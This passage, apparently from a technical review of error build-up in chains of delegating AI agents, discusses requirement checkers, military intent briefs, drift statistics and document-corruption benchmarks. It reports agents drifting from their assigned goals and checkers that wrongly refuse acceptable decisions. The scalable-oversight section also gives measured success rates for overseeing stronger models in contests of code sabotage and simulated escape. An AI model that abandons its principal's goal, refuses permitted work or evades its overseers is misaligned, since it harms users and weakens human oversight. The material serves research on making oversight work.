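Having ordinary code make the comparison can reduce a checker's blind spots. Chen and colleagues tested this with an orchestrator that listed each mandatory requirement as a word-for-word quotation from the request, paired with a condition that code could evaluate. For the laptops, the quotation "Buy nothing before I approve" might be paired with the condition that no order exists unless an approval exists. Software discarded any item whose quotation was not in the request, signed the list, and tested the final decision against it. If the decision failed, the agents had one chance to repair it. If it failed again, the system refused to act.

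In the study's adversarial runs with the small model Qwen3-8B, the code caught 78.7% of 61 decisions that violated a requirement. A language model that saw the same list and decisions caught 59.0%. In runs without an adversary, the code's false-alarm rate on 28 correct decisions was 43 percentage points lower than the language model's.

Because code evaluates a condition exactly, it misses a violation only if the list is wrong. The orchestrator's lists included the most important requirement in 81% of the tasks without an adversary. When Chen and colleagues supplied a perfect list, the system using Qwen3-8B never acted on a decision that violated a requirement, whatever the test condition. This follows from the design, but the share of correct decisions without an adversary also rose, from 44% to 60%. Many of the bad lists had treated preferences as mandatory, which made the software refuse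 acceptable decisions.

Repair was again weak, and the gain in safety came mostly from refusals. In 48 tasks with an unsigned version of the list and no adversary, 31 first decisions violated a requirement. After the check and the repair round, the number of correct decisions rose from at most 16 to 23. The system refused to act in 17 tasks and made an unsafe decision in 7.

The researchers also designed a test that examines the list before anyone signs it, for instance by searching the request for words such as "must" that no item covers. They applied it to the recorded runs afterwards. The table shows the results without an adversary. The first column is for an unchecked structured list.

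| Model | Unsafe: unchecked list | Unsafe: signed list and code check | Unsafe: with test of the list | Requests the test refused | Correct decisions it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 0% | 45.8% | 4 of 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 1 of 36 |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 22.2% | 0 of 36 |

The code check helped the model that often broke requirements but seems to have hurt the other two, although the study didn't test that difference for significance. Those two usually followed the list without a check, so the check had few errors to remove, and it enforced items that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. Correct decisions fell from 97% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b and from 92% to 78% for gemma-4-12b. In 8 of its 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list.

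Most of the requests that the final test refused would have ended in an unsafe decision or a refusal anyway, so the last column (8.3%, 2.8% and 0% of requests) is the better measure of wrongful refusals. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the test on requests from the same generator, with the same sentence patterns.

The tasks had three settings with whole-number values and a single level of delegation. They provide little evidence of how the method handles a requirement such as "reliability matters more than price", which is hard to turn into a condition. When code can express the condition, the method has a clear advantage for long chains because the orchestrator reads the request only once. Its extraction error therefore doesn't grow with depth, unlike the error in a standard that each layer restates. The tool-call checks in MasDrift have the same property.

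### Checkers that need checking

A manager with 31 agents can't inspect every plan, so it has to delegate the checking too. If each checker gets its standard from the checker above, the standard can deteriorate just as a brief does.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study a related arrangement in which a trusted AI system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Oversight succeeds only if every step does, so the overall probability is the product over the $n$ steps:

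$$P = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n.$$

One model of layered oversight rates overseers and the systems under them on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point advantage means 10 to 1 odds of winning. Adding steps between the first overseer and the strongest system makes the gap in ability at each step smaller but adds more chances to fail. If the strongest system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and neither side has an advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time. If overseeing is easier than evading oversight, so that the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, the success rate is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three. In this model, extra steps help only if overseeing is the easier task, and only up to a point.

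Engels and colleagues used contests between existing models to estimate the best achievable success at a gap of 400 points. It was 51.7% for judging a debate, 13.5% for a game of hidden roles, 10.0% for finding flaws planted in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. A judge who guessed would be right in half the debates. Success generally fell further at larger gaps.

These percentages don't transfer directly to ordinary delegation, because the overseen systems in the contests were trying to win, while a purchasing agent's subordinates are usually not trying to evade anything. The contests also tested only single steps, and the product assumes that the steps are independent. If failures tend to occur together, the product understates the chance of success, as it does with lost requirements. Han's later work covers only repeated checks of the same answer and includes no measurements from real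 nested systems.

The designer can avoid part of the problem by giving every checker the original request. A fifth-level checker then has as good a standard as the first, because the standard doesn't have to pass through the other checkers. The fifth-level checker may still have more trouble working out what the request requires of a narrow subtask.

### Commander's intent and briefing back

The same problem arose in armies long before it arose in software. The US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on command and control, tells commanders to state their intent, meaning the purpose and desired outcome of an operation, so that subordinates can act when the plan no longer fits. It adds that understanding the intent of the commander two levels up improves unity of effort. This also allows for legitimate changes of plan, since an officer who knows why that commander wants a bridge can sensibly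 decide what to do if it has been destroyed.

On its own, the rule doesn't bound accumulated error. Suppose each layer gives equal weight to its brief and to the objective of the layer above the one that wrote it:

$$e_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_{k-1} + w_k.$$

At layer 5, the standard deviation is 1.6 times one layer's noise, compared with 2.2 for layers that see only their briefs. At layer 100, it is 6.7 compared with 10, and it keeps growing because the objective two levels up has drifted as well. This may be good enough for a hierarchy of five levels, but a very deep chain needs the intent of the person at the top.

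A second military practice has the subordinate explain the task to the superior before acting. Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me*, an article for business leaders, describes the confirmation brief and the backbrief as companions to the statement of intent. Officers usually give a confirmation brief right after receiving an order, to show that they have understood it, and a backbrief after planning how to carry it out. In a delegation chain, the ordering agent could similarly report "I will place the order today" before doing so. If only the sourcing agent hears this report, it can check the report against the brief, which lowers the noise. If someone compares the report with the manager's message, they can discover that the approval requirement disappeared several layers earlier.

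There is little evidence for the effect of either practice. The manual's passage on intent gives reasons but no measurements. In one exercise, sixteen company commanders from four US Army battalions received written orders that included the battalion commander's intent. They wrote their own orders and briefed them back. Each then had to respond to two situations not anticipated in the orders. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched what they wanted. The researchers counted 11 after excluding matches that were accidental or only approximate.

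The exercise had no comparison group without a statement of intent or a briefing, so it can't show how much either one helped. Some officers had the intent in writing, briefed their plans back and still misjudged what their commander wanted. The officers who got it right referred specifically to the statement of intent when they explained their decisions, while those who got it wrong generally didn't mention it.

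## Whether measured drift in language models returns to the objective

If a pull back toward the original keeps error bounded in practice, measured errors should shrink after they have grown. Dongre and colleagues report this pattern in conversations with language models, but assuming that turns don't influence each other explains their data about as well. In experiments where models passed a text along without access to the original, the errors kept growing. Agents that could read their goal throughout sometimes returned to it after drifting, depending on the model and on how the goal was worded.

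### A fitted restoring force

Dongre and colleagues compared each test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation together with the user's original goal. At every point in a text, a language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. The researchers measured how far apart the two models' probabilities were at turn $t$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

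$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

where $q_t$ is the test model's distribution and $p_t$ is the reference model's. The divergence is zero if the two agree, and it grows as the test model favours text that GPT-4.1 would rarely produce.

In one eight-turn task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone while the user pushed for a more conversational style and then for a personal anecdote. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. In half the conditions, the researchers restated the goal at two fixed turns. They tested Qwen2 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

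Divergence did not climb steadily in either task. To find out why, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

If $b$ is negative, high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise. All six fits gave a negative $b$, which the paper interprets as a restoring force around an equilibrium at $-a/b$. The fraction of a deviation that carries over to the next turn is $1+b$, so $b$ corresponds to $-\lambda$. The process settles only if $b$ lies between $-2$ and 0.

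| Model | Reminders | $b$ | Carry-over $1+b$ | Estimated equilibrium | $R^2$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 | −0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 | −0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 | −0.89 |
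| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 | −0.82 |

$R^2$ is the share of variation in the changes that the line explains. The rank correlation is between $D_t$ and the change that follows it. The GPT-4.1 rows presumably compare the reference model with itself, although the paper elsewhere puts that divergence below 0.05.

### Regression to the mean

A slope can be negative even when no force pulls values back toward the average. After a six, the next roll of a die is 2.5 lower on average, and after a one, it is 2.5 higher. An extreme value is unusual, so the next value is likely to be less extreme.

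The same happens if the divergence at each turn is a fixed level plus independent noise with variance $v$. The next value does not depend on the present one, so whenever $D_t$ is one unit higher, the change that follows is one unit lower on average, and $b = -1$. The change has variance $2v$, because it is the difference between two independent values, and $D_t$ accounts for half of that. So $R^2$ is 0.5 and the correlation is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about $-0.71$. (For normal noise, the rank correlation is about $-0.69$.)

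Several reported values are close to these. Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of $-1$, and two of the $R^2$ values are 0.49. For Llama 3.1 70B, the divergence at one turn had almost no linear relation to the divergence at the next. Shuffling the turns of such a conversation would give about the same slope. The estimated equilibrium is then roughly the average of the measurements.

Measurement noise also moves the slope toward $-1$. If the researchers overestimate the divergence at one turn, it appears to fall at the next turn even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

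None of this contradicts the autoregressive model, because each turn may start afresh from the goal, as with a full pull ($\lambda = 1$). This is plausible because the passage and the constraints stayed in the model's instructions throughout the rewriting task. If so, however, the conversation was not a relay, and the slopes provide little evidence about how a model handles an inherited error.

The choice of reference model could also hide drift. GPT-4.1 received the same conversation as the test model, including any answers that had already departed from the user's goal. If those answers affected both models in the same way, the divergence would stay low while the conversation moved away from that goal.

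### What seven points can show

Each fit seems to rest on only seven data points. With seven points and no ties, a rank correlation equals $1 - S/56$ for some even whole number $S$, and all six reported correlations have this form. An eight-turn conversation contains seven changes from one turn to the next, so each fitted line probably describes one conversation or an average over several.

Slopes fitted to such short series are biased downward. A random walk has no level to which it returns, but over a few steps it stays near the average of those steps, so a fitted line shows a return to that average. In 1979, the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller worked out the distribution of the estimated slope when the true process is a random walk. Most of that distribution lies below zero, so ordinary significance tests detect a restoring force far too often.

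If $\phi$ is the true carry-over and $n$ is the number of points, a standard approximation for the bias is

$$-\frac{1+3\phi}{n}.$$

With $n = 7$, a random walk gives an average slope of about $-0.57$ instead of 0, and a pull of 0.1 gives $-0.63$ instead of $-0.1$. Independent noise gives $-1.14$ instead of $-1$. The approximation is rough for so few points, but the median of the six fitted slopes, $-1.15$, is close to the value for independent noise.

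The difference between no pull and a pull of 0.1 matters greatly in a long chain, but these data cannot distinguish the two. The standard errors of the fitted slopes, calculated from $R^2$ and seven points, range from 0.4 to 1.0. The Dickey-Fuller test requires a slope about 3 standard errors below zero with 25 observations, and even further below with fewer. Only the fit for Llama 3.1 8B without reminders is that far below zero, at 3.6 standard errors. The paper reports 95% confidence intervals for $b$ that are entirely negative, but these come from resampling equally short conversations, so the bias remains.

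Together, six slopes near or below $-1$ are more consistent with independent turns than with a random walk. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that divergence does not build up over eight turns when the goal stays in view, but much weaker evidence for a force that would reduce accumulated error.

### The effect of reminders

For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the fitted carry-over is $-1.44$. If this value were accurate, each deviation would change sign and grow by 44% at every turn, moving the process away from the estimated equilibrium. A poor fit more likely explains the value, because the reminders came at only two turns and a single line was fitted to all the turns. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The rise is small compared with the scatter around the fitted lines, which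 has a standard deviation of 4 to 5.

The paper's theoretical bound fails in the case where reminders are strong. Write $c$ for the carry-over, $\epsilon$ for the largest disturbance at one turn and $\bar\delta$ for the average reduction from reminders. The bound is

$$|D_t - D^*| \le c^t\,|D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\epsilon - \bar\delta}{1-c}.$$

If $\bar\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the right side eventually becomes negative, which a distance cannot be. With $c = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\bar\delta = 2$, it approaches $-2$. In a linear model, a constant reduction of $\bar\delta$ per turn would instead lower the equilibrium by $\bar\delta/(1-c)$ and leave the bound on the distance from it at $\epsilon/(1-c)$.

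Reminders seemed to help in the customer simulations. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12%, and scores from a language model judging how well the answers served the customer's goal rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Another table in the paper gives reductions in divergence of 16 to 42% for a slightly different set of models. The goal was already in the conversation, so if the improvement is real, restating a request can strengthen an agent's pull toward it even when the agent can already read it.

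### Relays without the original

Errors build up much more clearly when each step sees only the output of the previous one. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs each edit with its inverse. For example, a model splits a ledger into one file per expense category, and a fresh session then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so the benchmark can measure damage against it after every round trip. Each session received the current documents and an instruction, but never the original.

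After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The average over all 19 models was 50%. Laban and colleagues extended the relay to 100 interactions for four GPT models, and none of their scores levelled off. GPT-5.4's score fell from 73% at 20 interactions to 59% at 100.

However, the losses slowed down. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. It kept far more after ten and fifty round trips than the 56% and 5% that would have remained at a constant rate of loss. Re-anchoring cannot explain the slowdown, because no session had access to the original.

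A likelier reason is that some documents and edits are much harder than others. The model loses the fragile content early and handles the rest well. The researchers also repeated the same few edits on each document, and a document that has survived an edit once will probably survive it again. The pattern of sudden losses supports this explanation. In 13.9% of GPT-5.4's relays, the first round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. If every round trip carried that risk independently, 78% of relays would have had such a loss by the tenth, but only 55% did. A curve can therefore flatten well before the end of its scale without any restoring force.

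Sudden losses caused about 80% of the total damage. A model might reproduce a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points in one. That pattern fits poorly with normally distributed noise of the same size at every layer, and it makes short tests unreliable. GPT-5 scored 91.5% after one round trip and 48% after ten, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1% to 64%.

The documents deteriorated in these relays while the objective stayed intact, since every session received a correct instruction. Models also rewrite briefs, but briefs are usually much shorter, and short documents fared better. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents with 1,000 tokens and 60% of those with 10,000.

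Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later comment on the benchmark, describes it as a stress test with little human checking between steps, not a measure of production systems. It puts the degradation at roughly 19 to 34% for strong models and below 1% for Python code. It says verification loops and specialised tools can reduce the damage, but gives no measurements. In the original study, all four tested models did slightly worse when given basic tools for reading and writing files and running code.

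Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. Each translation started from the previous output, so the original was again unavailable. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle. After 100 round-trip translations through Thai, it described a small car that received 50,000 dollars in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Thai chains lost facts 2.5 to 5.4 times as fast as French ones, depending on the model and the type of text.

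In chains that mixed several languages and models, the original supported only 5 to 8% of the statements in the text after 10 rounds, and 4% after 100. The share fell little after round 10 because it was already close to zero.

In a French translation chain with the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) set close to zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly over the first two rounds and then also held steady, but for a different reason. The chain had apparently reached an attractor, a text that no longer changed when translated in both directions, and this text happened to be close to the source. At the highest temperature, accuracy kept falling.

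The wording of the instruction also affected the rate of loss. Stricter prompts preserved more of the original in Mohamed and colleagues' chains. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use language models, reran a telephone game with 15 agents and removed an instruction to pass messages on "as accurately as possible". The messages then lost their meaning faster. Such an instruction can reduce the noise at each layer, but it cannot restore what an earlier layer lost.

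### Agents that could read their goal

Language models do not always return to their original objective, even when they still have access to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as maximising profit, and stayed in the model's context throughout. The model then received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, but none contained an instruction to change goals.

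The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much of its budget the agent failed to invest in line with its goal. After 30 trading quarters, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it stated the emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue only its goal and ignore the other reduced drift sharply.

Returning to a goal was harder for the agents than keeping it. In a second experiment, the agent pursued a temporary goal for up to 64 quarters and then had to return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks they already held than to buy new ones.

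Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. Drift therefore seems to come more from the agent imitating its earlier behavior than from its distance from the goal in the text, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a long record of wrong actions weakens the agent's tendency to return to the objective more than a long stretch of irrelevant text does.

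Their score for purchases covers the whole evaluation period, so an agent that drifted early and then recovered would still have a positive score. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation but scored the current portfolio at each quarter, which allows drift to return to zero. One of its experiments also resembles the handoff of an inherited error. GPT-4o mini managed the portfolio for 30 quarters and drifted from the profit goal. Another model then took over for ten quarters, with the original system prompt and the full history.

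All the newer models had stayed on the goal almost perfectly when they managed the portfolio from the start. After a takeover, their behavior differed widely:

- Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, as layers that amplify inherited error would.
- The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the goal but did not fully return to it.
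- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned consistently.

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters on a temporary emissions goal and ten more in the phase when it should have returned to profit. Of the models that then took over its portfolio, only GPT-5.1 reliably corrected it within ten quarters. Most of the others invested their new budgets correctly but did not sell the wrong stocks they had inherited.

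In the autoregressive model, these agents had a small $\sigma$ because they added almost no new error, and a small $\lambda$ because they removed little of the existing error. A test that always starts from a correct state measures only $\sigma$, so it would have rated them highly. Similarly, an ordering agent that takes over a half-finished order for the wrong laptops might choose the remaining laptops well but never cancel the wrong ones.

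The wording of the goal made a large difference for GPT-5-mini, which returned fully to the objective only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks already held. So a request may need to say that it applies to work already done. How often a model followed the system prompt was a poor predictor of recovery. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among those that inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user message instead, but the reasoning version resisted inherited drift better than Qwen.

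Each condition had ten runs, and every takeover under outside pressure continued the same GPT-4o mini history. Because the size of the inherited error never varied, $\lambda$ is hard to estimate. An inherited history had a quite different effect in a second setting, a simulated emergency room, so the results may not carry over to other tasks. The successors also saw everything their predecessor had done. A layer that receives only a brief would have less bad behavior to imitate, but also less evidence that something had gone wrong.

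### How to estimate the pull and the noise

None of these experiments provides a value of $\lambda$ or $\sigma$ for a delegation chain. Each one either withheld the source from the models throughout, as the relays did, or kept it available throughout. An experiment that could identify both would vary source access and chain depth separately.

Attaching the original to an existing relay such as DELEGATE-52 would not work, because the original document is the correct answer and a model could copy it. A delegation task avoids this problem because each layer must derive a new subtask from what it receives.

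Suppose the manager's request includes enough examples of past choices for a careful reader to work out the 100-dollar premium. Researchers build chains of ten agents, one per layer, and give each agent the same number of tool calls. In one condition, each agent sees only its brief. In the other, it also sees the original request. After each handoff, the researchers ask a copy of the agent to choose between pairs of laptops and infer from its choices what premium it would pay. Because the copy is outside the chain, the questions cannot influence the layers below.

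The most efficient test needs only one layer. The researchers alter its brief so that the implied premium is 40 dollars too high or too low, then measure the error it passes on. The slope of the outgoing error against the incoming error is $1-\lambda$, or $a(1-\lambda)$ if the layer also amplifies error. The condition without access to the request gives $a$ alone. Because the researchers set the incoming error, they avoid the bias that Dickey and Fuller described. With 10 dollars of noise, 100 readings would give the slope a standard error of 0.025. Repeating the test with errors of 10 and 80 dollars would show whether the pull is linear or whether agents accept large errors as a change of plan.

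The scatter around the line measures the noise. Its standard deviation is $\sigma$ without access to the request. Access adds the error in reading the request, $\lambda^2\tau^2$, to the variance, so comparing the two conditions gives $\tau$.

The full chains then test whether the one-layer values predict the variance at deeper layers. If the incoming and outgoing errors follow the linear rule, the variance at layer $k$ should match the autoregressive curve with no further adjustment. If the variance grows faster, the errors may be correlated or the subtasks may be getting harder to relate to the request. Distinguishing a pull of 0.1 from no pull by two standard errors would take about 420 chains per condition at layer 3 but only about 27 at layer 10, so deep chains are worth testing even if few products use them.

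Each task needs many chains. The average error across them shows a consistent bias or a shared misreading, and the spread shows the random part. With only one chain per task, even across many tasks, the researchers could not tell whether an error came from chance or from a request that every agent misreads.

The researchers also have to vary the request, because variance can level off when a chain drifts toward the model's default. They could write requests that imply premiums of 60 and 100 dollars and compare the figures at layer 10. If re-anchoring works, most of the 40-dollar difference should remain. In a chain that contracts toward a default with a factor of 0.8 per layer, the difference would shrink to about 4 dollars.

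The researchers could delete the approval requirement from the brief at layer 3 and count how often layer 4 follows it anyway. That share estimates the recovery rate $r$ if layer 4 can read the original request; otherwise, it shows how often an agent asks for approval by habit. The researchers would need to estimate the loss rate $\varepsilon$ separately for the first handoff, where MasDrift found most of the losses.
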